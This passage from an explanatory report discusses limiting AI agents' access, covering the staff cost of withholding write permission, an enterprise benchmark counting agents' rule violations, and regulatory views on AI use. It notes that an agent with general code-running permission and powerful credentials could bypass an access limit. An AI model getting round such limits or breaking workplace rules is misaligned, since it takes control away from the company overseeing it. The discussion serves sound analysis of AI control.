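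The Code is also voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* describes it as one way for providers to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably welcome its attention to how people use models, since they think regulators should generally focus more on use than on development. They remain wary of stronger measures, and the Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) summarizes their recent case against extraordinary intervention.

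### What limits on access cost

Stix and colleagues acknowledge that limiting access makes a system less useful. The size of the loss depends on which permissions are removed. Removing permissions that the agent never uses has almost no downside, apart from the work of finding them.

An AI system also keeps much of the gain from information and computation when its actions are strictly limited. In the Era by Eon tests, GPT-5.6 Sol gained a great deal from running code, although it could only read the company's records. The manufacturer could get the same kind of benefit from an agent that cannot change orders. But the manufacturer would have to restrict what the agent's code can reach, because general permission to run code with powerful credentials would let the agent bypass the limit.

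Withholding write permission takes more staff time. If 30 of the 70 invoice queries settled each day require a correction, and a clerk takes two minutes to check and enter each one, the limit adds an hour of work a day. In return, a person sees every change before it takes effect, and at least one clerk stays in practice. The clerk may begin to enter corrections without checking them, and the company would then get only part of the protection for the time spent.

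A limit can also stop the agent from doing the work. Amazon's Nova Pro showed a similar pattern in the enterprise benchmark. It was among the four models with the fewest violations, but it did only 30 of its 122 answered runs correctly. In another 64, it broke no rule but failed to do the job. A company that judged its agents only by their violations might choose Nova Pro, but its staff would soon ask for an agent that could do the work.

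Safety and limited access can conflict. A model often can't tell whether a request is harmful unless it knows who is asking and why. For example, the same persuasive email could be advertising or part of a fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that giving the model enough private information to judge would violate the principle of least privilege and create new opportunities for data theft. They conclude that the main defenses should be elsewhere, such as in the software that filters email.

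Whether companies will accept these harms depends partly on whether anyone can trace them to the company responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast self-driving cars with social media. The self-driving company Cruise fell behind its more careful rival Waymo, partly because regulators revoked its license. Social media companies have faced weaker pressure because it is hard to prove which harms their recommendation algorithms cause. The manufacturer will know by the end of the month if its agent pays the wrong supplier. But if it slowly loses the ability to buy valves without the agent, no single event will make it reconsider using the agent to save an hour a day.
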